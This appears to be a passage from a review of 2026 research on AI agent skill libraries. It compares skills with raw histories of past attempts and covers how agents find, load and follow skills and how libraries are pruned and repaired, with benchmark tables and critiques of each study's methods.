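- Jiang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, took the same sets of five attempts and gave the agent either cleaned-up traces of them or a skill written from them.
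- Li, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedEvo*, let GPT-6 Astra practise each simulated robot task in one scene and then tested fresh agents in new scenes. The agents received either code skills with written "lessons" about when to use them, or the programs and feedback from the practice.

| Study | No experience | Past attempts | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 51.0% | 71.1% |
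| Jiang and colleagues, two agents | 59.1% | 55.9% | 61.9% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 29.8% | 30.2% |

In the first two studies, agents given records of past attempts did worse than agents given no experience. The effect probably depends on how the agent receives the records. Agents do badly when they have to read their whole history before every task, but a few relevant records help.

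The 20-point gap for Opus 4.6 overstates the usual advantage of skills. Opus gained 8.4 points from its library, the most of the eleven models Zhao and colleagues tested, while the average gain was 1.8. They ran the history control only on Opus. The paper's appendix also gives a lower score for the control, 47.4%. Neither 47.4% nor 51.0% is possible from a single pass over the benchmark's 166 tasks, so the control may have covered fewer tasks.

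In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, agents with skills outscored agents with traces by 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.4. Agents with traces ran out of time in 10.6% of runs, compared with 4.4% for agents with skills and 1.7% for agents with neither. The traces still contained long explorations and dead ends, and the agents spent time on them. Agents with skills misapplied or ignored the skill in 10.0% of their runs.

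Whether skills or traces worked better also depended on the benchmark and on how many of the source attempts had succeeded. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.3-Codex did better with skills than with traces for every mix of successes and failures, and it did worse with any set of traces than with no experience. On a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with traces than with skills in five of six mixes. When all five source attempts had failed, traces beat skills in five of the six model-benchmark pairings.

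The benefit of skills came from more than shortening the record. On 26 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, Jiang and colleagues found that agents succeeded 47.7% of the time with a short plan made from the task's instructions, 59.2% with a general template that starts with testing, 62.3% with traces, and 79.2% with skills. A language model that compared matched runs attributed 65.7% of the skills' effects to providing a usable procedure and 4.5% to supplying missing facts. This bears on whether agents benefit from procedures or from information, a question SkillsBench left open, but only for skills drawn from attempts at the same task, because an agent's own attempts are unlikely to supply facts it lacks.

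### What it costs to reread

A skill library should cost less to use than raw logs of past attempts because the agent has less to read. In *EmbodiedEvo*, using skills and lessons instead of the raw history took 11.3% fewer tokens and cost 53.0% less, with about the same success. The cost fell more than the token count because providers charge less for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed, and the skills cut uncached input by 87.9%.

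Keeping everything isn't always more expensive, though. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of remembering across six kinds of work, such as querying an unfamiliar database and forecasting sales. None of the systems is a skill library, but the playbook, which the system updates after each task, comes close. The table shows results for GPT-5.4. Gain is the share of the possible improvement that each system achieved over the same system without memory.

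| What the agent keeps | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Extracted memories, retrieved when relevant (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Its own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| A playbook (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.80 |

The playbook cost more than three times as much as the full history and produced less than half the gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did better with its full history (25.4%) than with notes (18.2%), at about the same cost. The margins of error are wide (±9.1 points for GPT-5.4's full history), but these results don't suggest that summarising saves much money over a run of this length, since writing and maintaining the summary also uses tokens.

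### What happens after a hundred tasks

Over a long enough run, a full history outgrows the model's context, so the agent has to summarise it, search it or throw some of it away. If each finished task leaves a record of 5,000 tokens, the hundredth task begins with about 500,000 tokens of history and the thousandth with about 5 million. In ContinualSkillBench, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote an average of 41 skills per domain. At about 100 tokens each, their descriptions would take up only about 4,000 tokens.

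In a small experiment, Guan and colleagues replaced the skill library with an index of Opus 4.7's earlier healthcare trajectories and retrieved relevant snippets for each new task. With every task counted, the agent scored 0.574, compared with 0.631 with skills, 0.658 with its full context and 0.422 starting from scratch. Retrieved snippets therefore kept most of the benefit of experience but did worse than skills. This is a hint that skills may work better than raw experience once the full history no longer fits in context, but the experiment covers one model in one domain, and a large skill library would also need searching.

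The comparisons described here are too short to settle whether skill libraries beat raw experience, so any expectation that libraries will win after a thousand tasks is an extrapolation. ContinualSkillBench has the longest streams, at 100 tasks, and the agents in SkillEvolBench learn from 15 tasks before moving to another kind of work. Asawa and colleagues say that their sequences of tens of tasks are shorter than those that matter most in practice, and that longer ones would be expensive and hard to validate.

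Changes in the environment may matter as much as length. In one test by Asawa and colleagues, a database changes its table names and formats halfway through, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The researchers measured how much each system gained on the first task after such changes, before it had any new feedback. Sonnet with notes did best, although it adapted less well afterwards, and GPT-5.4 with its full history kept almost nothing of what it had learned. Distilled knowledge may therefore survive such changes better than a log in which old and new facts look alike.

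### Sharing and checking what an agent has learned

Li and colleagues also tested whether weaker models could use GPT-6 Astra's skills on the robot tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.2% of the time without experience, 2.5% with skills from its own practice and 12.0% with Astra's skills. GPT-5.6 Luna never succeeded without Astra's skills and reached 5.5% with them. Both models could follow procedures that they had failed to discover. The researchers didn't test Sol or Luna with Astra's raw history, so the experiment shows that skills can transfer experience between models, but not whether raw history could do the same.

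Some of that knowledge applied to robot tasks in general. On twelve tasks, skills from practising the same task raised Astra's success rate by 21.4 points, and skills from deliberately mismatched tasks still raised it by 16.7. Habits such as checking that the gripper holds an object before moving are useful in almost any task.

Skills are also easier to check than logs. A person can read and correct a one-page skill, whereas an episode in *EmbodiedEvo* used about four million tokens. But checking matters more for skills. In *SkillFlow*, mistakes in a skill tended to spread to later tasks in the same family, and the models that gained most were those that could repair bad skills. Logs contain mistakes too, but they also keep the evidence needed to find them.

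An agent can keep both a skill library and its raw experience, but the raw experience helps only if the agent uses it. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot agent that had written notes and could also look through an archive of images and robot positions from earlier attempts, but rarely did so. On one task, the agent stopped too early in all ten episodes without the notes and in five of ten with them, and access to the archive did not change that count.

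*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a more active way to use the record, in games whose rules the agent has to work out. An earlier version of the agent kept its memory as prose and compressed 2,416 entries into 106. Its successor keeps a complete log of its actions, writes each rule it infers as a script, and runs the script against the log. Any mismatch shows that the rule is wrong. Every move in the game lowers the score, but running a script on old moves does not, so the agent can test a rule many times without losing points.

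## Choosing and using skills during long tasks

In most experiments so far, the harness either put the right skill in the prompt or installed only the few skills a task needed. An agent with a real library must notice that a skill applies, pick the right one, load it when needed and follow it. Several studies from 2026 measure how often agents fail at these steps.

### Opening a skill and following it

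*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired 79 public skills with 177 tasks. As in ordinary use, the agent saw only a skill's name, short description and location until it opened the file. The study recorded whether the agent opened the right skill and how much of the skill's procedure it then followed. It scored only steps that a strong model wouldn't take without the skill, such as limiting requests per user instead of per network address.

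| Model | Opened the skill, Claude Code | Steps followed once open | Opened the skill, Codex | Steps followed once open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 63% | 97% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 61% | 84% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 64% | 88% | 63% |
| MiniMax M3 | 83% | 59% | 86% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 45% | 59% | 68% | 30% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34% | 58% | 71% | 53% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 64% | 71% | 60% |
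| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 59% | 65% | 57% |

In Claude Code, the bottom three models opened the skill in only about a third of runs, but once they opened it, they followed nearly as much of it as the best models did. In Codex, the same three opened it about twice as often, while GPT-5.5 followed much less of it, so these rates depend on the harness as well as the model.

Han and colleagues put the whole skill into Codex's initial instructions to test whether the short description was keeping models from using it. More runs then used the skill, and the models that had opened skills least often gained most. Among runs that used the skill under either setup, scores hardly differed. Skills with obscure names, such as moltbook-validator, gained most, so a clear name is probably the easiest improvement a skill's author can make.

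Some models open skills too readily. In one test, 53 tasks shared a topic with a skill but didn't call for its procedure, such as a release note for a piece of software. Six models behaved alike on 44 of them. On the other nine, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened the unneeded skill seven times. The models that used skills best on tasks within their scope also tended to open unneeded skills most often. However, a model that seldom opens any skill will seldom open an unneeded one, even if it is no better at judging the task.

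Following only part of a skill may be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues scored how closely agents followed skills, giving zero if the agent never opened the skill and otherwise 0.7 times the share of steps followed plus 0.3 times the share of prohibitions respected. The best average was 0.613, by GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. The researchers then compared 779 runs that used the skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any library. Runs that scored below about 0.5 completed less of the task than the agent did without skills, and runs above 0.5 completed more. Han and colleagues think an agent that adopts a skill's tools or format but then abandons its procedure loses the benefits of both the skill and its own approach. That is plausible, but a run that goes badly for some other reason would also score lower on both skill-following and task completion.

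### From one skill to 2,000

The same study varied the size of the library in Claude Code, installing the right skill alone or with 9, 19 or 29 others picked at random. Most of the loss came between one skill and ten, especially for weaker models, and going from ten to 30 changed little. When a run failed to use the right skill, the agent had usually opened none. It opened a wrong one in at most a few percent of runs, and this was mostly a skill with a broad description, such as the one for test-driven development.

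This is better evidence than SkillsBench's comparison of tasks with few and many skills, because the tasks stay the same. But the other skills are chosen at random, so few of them resemble the right one and the choice is easy. An agent with ten skills for writing reports would probably choose the wrong one more often.

In a much larger library, the harness has to search for skills first. *Group of Skills* (Zeng, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills. Its system, GoSkills, prepares small groups in advance, each with a lead skill and up to two supporting ones. For each task, it selects up to three groups and keeps at most four skills in total. It adds these to the prompt with labels for where to start, what supports the lead skill, what to check and what to avoid. For an invoice fraud task, the lead skill covered approximate text matching, and the supporting skills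 covered PDFs and spreadsheets.

The table shows GPT-5.4's average scores with a library of 2,000 skills.

| What the agent received | SkillsBench | ALFWorld | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 25.3% | 83.6% | 52.8% |
| The task's own skills (SkillsBench) or the whole library (the others) | 28.9% | 92.5% | 44.9% |
| The four most similar skills | 34.0% | 92.5% | 48.3% |
| Graph of Skills, which adds skills that others depend on | 35.7% | 91.8% | 46.1% |
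| GoSkills | 39.4% | 95.5% | 60.7% |

Library size made little difference to GoSkills. It scored 39.9% on SkillsBench with 1,000 skills and 39.4% with 2,000, and the agent's working time was almost constant for libraries of 200 or more. The agent never sees more than four skills, so a bigger library can hurt only if the search misses relevant skills more often. That apparently didn't happen with up to 2,000 skills. Putting the whole library in the prompt took 2.95 million input tokens per game on ALFWorld, compared with 35,000 for GoSkills.

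The advantage of groups over simpler searches is less certain. GoSkills beat Graph of Skills by 3.7 points on SkillsBench, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 10.4. One of the baselines also looks too weak. Agents given the task's own skills scored lower than agents that relied on a search of 2,000 skills, which is hard to reconcile with the 16-point gain SkillsBench reports from such skills.

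On Terminal-Bench 2, agents using the three simpler methods did worse than agents without skills, with all six models that Zeng and colleagues tested. The skill library came from other fields, and a few partly relevant skills in the prompt seem to have distracted the agents. Agents using GoSkills still beat those without skills by 3.0 to 7.9 points.

### Searching 34,000 public skills

Most people don't have a skill library written for their tasks. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 public skills and tested models on 84 SkillsBench tasks under conditions increasingly close to ordinary use. Each model attempted every task three times per condition.

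| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's own skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Task's own skills, and the agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| The same, plus similar skills from the collection | 43.5% | – | 33.7% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the task's own skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
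| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain shrank from 20.0 points to 3.0, a remaining difference of about eight attempts out of 252 that could be chance. Claude loaded all of a task's own skills in 49% of runs when only those were available, and in 31% when similar skills were available too. The similar skills came from a search for the task, so they were harder to rule out than the random ones in Skill-Use. Kimi loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs and did no better when told to load them all, so loading more skills doesn't always help.

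The search also missed relevant skills. When the task description was the only query, the top five results contained 47.0% of the skills that belonged to the task. Claude raised this to 65.5% by writing its own queries, reading the results and searching again, using both keywords and embeddings. With keywords alone, it found 26.6%. Voyager's search had the right skill in its top five 96.5% of the time, but it had to find only one skill in a far smaller library.

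When the collection lacked skills written for the task, Claude opened a skill in only 16% of runs, which was sensible because the skills it found seldom fit. Kimi and Qwen opened skills more often and scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than they did without skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that poor skills mislead weaker models, but these losses are too small to establish that.

The study also gives reason to doubt that SkillsBench's skills are typical of public ones. For a task about counting flood days at river stations, the three supplied skills gave the interface to call, the address of the threshold data, and code for the count. Public collections will rarely have skills that together come so close to a solution.

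### Rewriting what the search finds

An agent can also adapt skills before using them. In the method that worked best, the agent reads the task and the skills it found, makes a trial attempt, and judges the result without the benchmark's verifier. It then writes a new set of skills for the task, keeping what helped and combining pieces from several sources.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which come with no skills of their own.

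| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 57.7% | 46.6% | 44.7% |
| Skills from the collection | 61.4% | 50.6% | 44.2% |
| The same skills, rewritten for the task | 65.5% | 56.2% | 49.1% |

In one task, the agent had to split a neural network's computation across several processors. It found two relevant skills but opened only one, which didn't explain how to pass gradients between processors, and its program failed. After the skills were rewritten so that one included the missing technique from the other, the agent's program passed every test.

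Claude's gain of 7.8 points is 21 more successes in 267 attempts, a little under two standard errors, though the other two models also improved. Some of the gain may come from the trial attempt, which the agent without skills did not get. But on SkillsBench, when the collection lacked the task's own skills, the same kind of trial left Claude at 37.9%, against 38.4% before. With those skills in the collection, rewriting raised Claude from 40.1% to 48.2%, and Qwen gained about four points. A trial attempt therefore seems to help mainly when the search has found skills worth adapting. Kimi was the exception and fell from 33.5% to 26.7%.

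A less demanding method improves each skill on made-up test questions, without seeing the real task. With skills improved this way, Claude scored 63.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 42.0% on SkillsBench. This work could be done once for a large library, whereas rewriting skills for the task requires a full trial run each time.

### Needs that appear partway through

All of these methods choose skills from the opening request, which may not show every skill the task needs. An agent merging a folder of invoices may discover that the ninth file is a photograph and need a skill for reading text in images. A skill can also stop being useful partway through a task. An agent booking travel needs to look up a passport number only once, and using that skill again wastes steps.

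*Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on AppWorld, where agents complete everyday tasks through the programming interfaces of apps. The paper looked at moments when the agent needed a skill that the request gave no hint of. Skills chosen at the start included a suitable one in 11.5% of these cases, compared with 38.5% when the harness searched again at every step. The first figure was bound to be low because of how the cases were selected. More surprisingly, the repeated search still missed more than 60% of them.

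Searching again also created a new problem, because the search used only the current situation. A skill for finding the cheapest fare may match the page on the screen but conflict with the customer's demand for a refundable ticket, which the agent settled ten steps earlier. Adding the complete history to the query lowered the share of suitable skills to 34.6%, because the query then contained too much irrelevant detail.

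The researchers' system, JitSkill, keeps a compact account of progress and searches with that:

1. Fixed rules extract the goal, the completed actions with their results, and the failed actions from the log into a short text record.
2. A version of Qwen3 8B compresses the latest action and its result, together with its previous summary, into 16 lists of numbers. This summary stays the same size however long the task becomes.
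3. A small trained model scores every skill in the library against the record and the summary. The harness adds up to three skills to the prompt, within 1,200 tokens that also have to hold the record.
4. The main model, Qwen3.8 27B, reads the skills, the record and the numerical summary, and takes the next action. The result feeds back into the first step.

| | SkillsBench | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench (customer service) |
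|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 6.1% | 69.3% | 38.6% |
| Best rival that chooses skills at the start | 12.6% | 86.9% | 48.3% |
| Best rival that chooses during the task | 13.0% | 90.5% | 48.3% |
| JitSkill | 15.7% | 92.4% | 49.2% |

JitSkill had the highest score on all three benchmarks, but by narrow margins. Lin and colleagues report a 20.6% relative improvement over the strongest rival on SkillsBench, or 41 successes against 34 in 261 attempts. In ALFWorld rooms it hadn't seen before, JitSkill tied with one rival at 88.3%. Its gains over using no skills are much larger and certainly real.

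The SkillsBench scores are low for this model, which solved about three times as many tasks without skills in Vals AI's rerun. Lin and colleagues' agent was probably held back by its 32,768-token context, so JitSkill's advantage might differ in a harness with a larger context.

The clearest evidence that the timing of skill selection matters comes from tests that removed one part of JitSkill at a time. When the harness chose skills only once, at the start, with everything else unchanged, success fell by 8.9 points on AppWorld and 10.7 on ALFWorld. Removing either the text record or the numerical summary lowered success by about six points. ALFWorld success was also lower with five skills per step (89.8%) than with three (92.4%).

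The AppWorld results by difficulty are less favourable to skills than the overall figures.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 83.0% | 70.1% | 61.9% |
| Skills chosen once, at the start | 85.4% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| Skills chosen at every step from the current situation | 88.3% | 75.0% | 55.6% |
| JitSkill | 89.5% | 80.6% | 64.6% |

Lin and colleagues stress that JitSkill's lead over choosing skills from the current situation grows with task difficulty, from 1.2 points to 9.0, but much of that growth comes from the other method getting worse. Compared with using no skills, JitSkill gained 6.5, 10.5 and 2.7 points from the easiest level to the hardest, and the 2.7 points amount to about five attempts out of 189. On the hardest tasks, JitSkill mostly avoided the harm that the other two methods caused. It may also have helped agents recover from errors. After at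 least one error message, agents with JitSkill completed 72.8% of tasks, compared with 68.8% and 64.2% for the two simpler methods, which both did worse than using no skills.

### Running a skill in a separate context

Even a well-chosen skill adds text to a context that is filling up. A harness can instead hand the job to a subagent, a second copy of the model that starts with an empty context, reads the skill, does the work and returns only the result. Suppose a task has three parts that each take 40,000 tokens of reading and reasoning. A single agent ends up with 120,000 tokens in its context. If three subagents each get 5,000 tokens of background and return 1,000, no context exceeds 45,000 tokens, but the total across all contexts rises to 153,000.

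*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compared loading a skill's text into the main agent's context with running the same skill in a subagent. On SkillsBench, with the benchmark's expert-written skills, loading the text did as well as using subagents or better for every model. Those skills mostly describe relevant knowledge and rarely specify inputs and outputs, so the main agent can't easily hand a subagent a self-contained job.

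The researchers then had models write new skills from successful attempts, with minimal human help. Each skill describes its expected input and output. For example, one skill takes the path of a security scanner's report, a severity filter and the required columns, and returns a list of records with eight named fields. Running these skills in subagents worked better than loading their text, and smaller models gained most. The design resembles the options framework in reinforcement learning.

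The new skills cover only the 64 of 87 tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had solved at least once in three runs, and they came from attempts at those same tasks. Both ways of running the skills had this advantage, so the comparison is fair, but it provides little evidence about skills for unfamiliar work. The prompt also told the agent to use the listed skills whenever possible, which avoids the failure to open them that Skill-Use found.

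With GPT-5.3-Codex and Kimi K2.6, subagents shrank the largest context on more than 80% of tasks but used substantially more tokens in total. When the researchers added descriptions of irrelevant tools to the starting context, success fell less with subagents than without them. With Qwen3.5 9B, they also sorted the library into a hierarchy, so that the agent first picked a category and then a skill. This worked best when the agent opened categories in the main context and ran skills as subagents.

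### What the evidence covers on task length

None of these studies measures how much skills help at different task lengths. Several assume that length matters and test something related to it. AppWorld's levels rank tasks by difficulty, not by number of steps, as Lin and colleagues point out. Piriyakulkij and colleagues lengthened the starting context but kept the tasks the same. The most direct evidence comes from the web experiments, where ASI's functions helped much more on longer tasks than on ordinary ones. *SkillHorizon* varied the size of its tasks, but every agent in it had skills.

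In one of the two environments in *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), agents turn real design files, some with more than 70 screens, into working websites, and runs average about 70 to 100 tool calls. In a small test with seven pairs of runs on three tasks, the researchers removed the expert-written skill. Three language models scored how well the agents worked, from 1 to 5.

| Harness | Pairs of runs | Without the skill | With the skill | Difference |
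|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2 | 2.06 | 2.93 | +0.87 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 3.23 | 3.38 | +0.15 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 2.78 | 2.83 | +0.05 |
| All | 7 | – | – | +0.33 |

Codex gained most because, without the skill, it rarely previewed the site and fixed what was wrong. But the scoring criteria follow the same workflow as the skill, so an agent that reads the skill also learns how the judges will score its work. Two other results are less open to that objection. Only two of the seven runs without the skill produced a website that could go online, and Claude Code's average cost fell from $6.45 to $3.75 with the skill. The agents without the skill had only a one-line description of the task, so some of the difference may come from the missing instructions. Gupta and Chandwani call the test underpowered and treat its results as a direction for further work.

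## What it costs to keep a library in working order

Most of the comparisons above count only the resources an agent uses while solving a task. Somebody also has to write and test each skill, and correct it when the software it describes changes. Li's review of 124 papers found that benchmarks seldom report how a library develops over time, so figures for this work come from scattered studies.

| Cost | When it arises | How studies measure it |
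|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking | Once per skill, and again after each revision | Tokens or dollars for practice attempts, drafting and test runs |
| Loading | Every task, and often every model call | Tokens per task with and without skills |
| Search | Every task or every step | Success lost when the agent gets the wrong skill |
| Repair | When a tool, website or package changes | Tokens per repair, and the share of outdated content found |
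| Merging duplicates | At intervals | Model calls per pass over the library |
| Removing harmful skills | After enough uses to judge them | Extra model calls, and the number of uses needed |

### Writing, testing and loading

Testing a skill takes far more tokens than writing it down. *SkillGen* (2026) counts every token used to produce one skill, from the first practice attempts to the final check. The total ranged from 2.2 million to 10.2 million tokens across benchmarks and averaged 5.6 million, or about $8.20 at GPT-5.4-mini's prices. *Evolve Where It Matters* breaks down the tokens used to revise skills after failed tasks. Trial runs of the skills took 45% to 50%, finding the cause of each failure took 33% to 38%, and the agent that maintains the skills took only 3% to 7%.

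Skills can also make each task more expensive. In *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents used 489,000 tokens per task without skills and 621,000 with skills that people had written. The increase may come from the extra steps an agent takes to follow a more thorough procedure, rather than from the length of the skills. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) bases the finding in its title on 40 tasks and calculates each bill from the provider's prices for cached input, uncached input and output.

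If the harness sends skill descriptions with every model call, even skills the agent never opens use tokens. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), agents on AppWorld received an index of 62 skills. At about 100 tokens per description, an index that size adds about 6,000 tokens to each call and 250,000 over 40 calls, although providers would charge less for the cached part. The paper suggests that long tasks make up for the index because skills save steps, but it didn't measure the index separately in any run. Because the harness sends the index again at every step, a long task makes up for it only if the skills shorten the task.

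An agent that searches for skills doesn't have to read the index, but it may retrieve the wrong skill. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* attributes most of the performance loss in growing libraries to agents choosing the wrong skill, and finds that the effect of the longer context is indistinguishable from zero.

### Library drift

*Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui et al., ICML 2026) describes how a library that nobody prunes could get worse as it grows. The system keeps adding skills without checking whether they help, and outdated and near-identical skills crowd the good ones out of the search results. The agent then follows a bad skill and fails, with no error message that points to the skill. The paper defines a library as having drifted when the agent's expected success rate is lower with the library than without skills.

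The experiment used 100 short programming problems, chosen because Claude Opus 4.7 had failed each of them at least once in five attempts. Over 100 rounds, the model practised on 60 of the problems, and its progress was measured on the other 40. After each failure, a separate model call labelled what went wrong, and after three failures of the same kind, the model wrote a skill. For each problem, a router, also a model call, chose one skill or none.

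Three rules keep this library in order. The system retires a skill after 100 uses if its failures exceed its successes by at least a tenth of its uses. It keeps at most 50 skills active and drops the one with the worst record if adding a new skill would exceed that limit. It also gives the model a fixed guide to writing skills. With all three rules, the success rate rose from 25.8% at the start to an average of 58.4% over the last ten rounds.

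The table shows the average change in success between the first ten rounds and the last ten, over three runs.

| Version | Change (points) | Skills active at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | +32.8 | 50 |
| Skills written but never given to the agent | +0.2 | 42 |
| Best search result always used, without a router | +7.7 | 42 |
| No guide to writing skills | +18.7 | 50 |
| Strict retirement after 20 uses | −1.9 | 2 |
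| Similar failure labels not merged | +37.4 | 50 |
| No check for failures that a skill already covers | +36.3 | 50 |
| Limit of 100 skills | +31.7 | 100 |
| Guide rewritten every ten rounds | +37.2 | 50 |

Zhang and colleagues present the second and fifth rows as reproducible triggers of drift, but neither involves a library that has grown too large. In one, the agent never received its skills, so it was working without any. In the other, strict retirement emptied the library, so any harm came from pruning too much, and the fall of 1.9 points is less than one problem in 40. No version removed both the limit and the retirement rule, so the experiment never let a library grow unchecked. The closest test doubled the limit, which left the average gain about the same but made it vary much more between runs, from 17 to 44 points.

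The researchers' account is better supported by their test of the system without a router. That version gave the agent a skill on 98% of problems, compared with 73% in the complete system, and lost three quarters of the gain, so being able to decline a poor match evidently matters a great deal. The researchers also cite SkillsBench's result for cold-start skills as a symptom of drift, but in that experiment the model wrote skills for one task at a time and did not build up a library.

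The retirement rule can delete skills that help. It scores a skill by its successes minus its failures, divided by its uses, and deletes any skill that scores −0.10 or lower after 100 uses, which means a success rate of 45% or less. On problems that the model solves about a quarter of the time, it would delete a skill that raised success to 40%. The strict version deletes any skill with a success rate of 50% or less after 20 uses, which probably explains why only two skills survived. Zhang and colleagues also derive a guarantee that success can't fall more than 35 points below the level without skills. The derivation assumes that the score measures what a skill adds, and the guarantee rules out nothing for an agent that starts at 26%, because its success can't fall by more than 26 points.

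*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a system that tracks a skill's usefulness separately from how well the model does the task. The system removed one skill after its estimated usefulness fell to −0.11, with the entire margin of error below zero. It retired another because the model's success had risen from 50% to 97% while the skill added nothing. It kept a third skill, which showed a small benefit of 0.07 after 310 comparisons.

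Judging skills accounts for most of the extra model calls in the Library Drift experiment. The complete system made about 14,500 calls per run, including 4,299 to judge failures and only 152 to write skills. When the agent never received its skills, the system made 10,100. A run took 6.5 hours instead of 2.3. Collecting evidence also takes time, which matters more outside a benchmark. A skill that a company uses once a week needs almost two years to reach 100 uses.

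*Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by the same researchers, applies the same rules to an agent that repairs real software. Success on 60 held-out tasks rose from 65% to a peak of 87% within 20 rounds. That peak is the best of 20 noisy measurements, and the paper reports no control run without skills. On the programming problems, the agent that never received skills also scored 9 points higher in its best round than in its first, so the true gain is probably well below 22 points.

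Adding skills wasn't enough in other experiments either. In *Selm* (2026), a library for spreadsheet tasks grew from five skills to ten while accuracy stayed at 17.5%. In the next round the system added two skills and marked down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%, though either change could be responsible. Zhao and colleagues found that the stronger agents in *SkillFlow* tended to finish with fewer skills, which they had revised repeatedly. But revision can also bloat a skill. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, some of them about particular cells such as P6 and Q6, because the model kept patching it without seeing why it had made the earlier edits.

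### SkillOps: contracts, a graph and two loops

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) treats a skill library as software that accumulates technical debt, meaning small unfixed defects that cause trouble later. It describes each skill by a five-part contract. For the invoice skill, the contract would list what the skill needs before it can run (a folder of invoices), the operation (the steps and script), what it produces (a ledger), a check on the product (comparing totals), and its known ways of failing (dates with day and month reversed).

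SkillOps keeps a graph with four kinds of links between skills. A dependency link means that one skill produces something another needs, and a compatibility link means that their formats match. The other two kinds mark duplicate skills and skills that reach the same goal by different methods. If the invoice skill produces a text file and a reporting skill needs a spreadsheet, the two have a dependency link but no compatibility link, so SkillOps inserts an adapter to convert the file.

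Two loops use the graph:

1. The task-time loop finds skills that match the task and whose requirements are met, then joins them into a plan along the links. It adds missing checks and adapters, and replaces or repairs a skill that fails.
2. The library-time loop runs between tasks. It scores each skill on how often it helps, how many duplicates it has, whether its formats fit its neighbours, how often it fails and whether it has a check. It then merges, repairs or retires skills and adds checks and adapters.

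On ALFWorld, with a library of 200 skills, the full system succeeded on 79.5% of tasks. Removing the library-time loop, which maintains the library, lowered success to 71.9%, a drop of 7.6 points or 14 of 185 tasks. Removing the task-time loop lowered it to 15.7%, mostly because this also removed the planner.

SkillOps's 79.5% success rate is hard to interpret. A plan counts as a success if its list of actions exactly matches an annotated one, and nothing is carried out in the simulated house. The skills come from SkillsBench, which covers office and technical work, so it is unclear how they would help with household chores. In one test, a language model that planned with the same task details as SkillOps also reached 79.5%. According to the paper's appendix, the 200-skill library contained no artificial damage, but the main text gives a damage rate of 15% at that size.

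In a cleaner test, seven other agents received the maintained library and nothing else changed. Their success rose by 0 to 2.9 points, averaging 1.3. But a maintenance pass over 2,000 skills took only nine model calls and about 10,800 tokens, because most of it relied on simple rules.

### Artificial damage and natural decay

To test larger libraries, Song and colleagues damaged skills in six ways. They copied a skill under another name, changed its references to point to old software versions, deleted its checklist, deleted its scripts, gave it the wrong output type, or labelled it for a very narrow use. Half of the skills in the 2,000-skill library were damaged versions, and the rest were originals and exact copies.

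Missing scripts and deleted checklists resemble the clutter in a library where people copy and edit each other's skills, but they are a poor model of skills that go out of date. SkillOps restores a missing script from an intact copy elsewhere in the library. When a package renames a command, every copy of the skill is wrong at once, and the library doesn't contain the new name. An outdated command is also harder to detect by rule than a deleted checklist, because it looks like any other command.

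Skills often seem to go out of date on their own. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 22 of 49 real skills had at least one confirmed mismatch with the current state of the packages, web addresses or services they relied on. Simple monitoring doesn't help much. A program that checks every address and version number in a skill raised false alarms in 40% of the cases where nothing important had changed, because many addresses and version numbers appear only in comments and examples. Fan and colleagues' system, SkillGuard, first decides which details the skill depends on. It flagged 14 of the 49 skills. Of these, 12 were among the 22 outdated ones, and the researchers later found that the other two were outdated as well.

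Repair succeeds much more often when the model knows exactly what is wrong. In tests by Fan and colleagues, a model repaired 10% of cases when it learned only that a skill was out of date, and 78% when it also saw which detail had become invalid, using about 10,000 tokens per skill. They counted a repair as successful if the new value had replaced the old one, without running the skill. The method failed in all three cases where a service had changed how users log in, which takes more than replacing a value.

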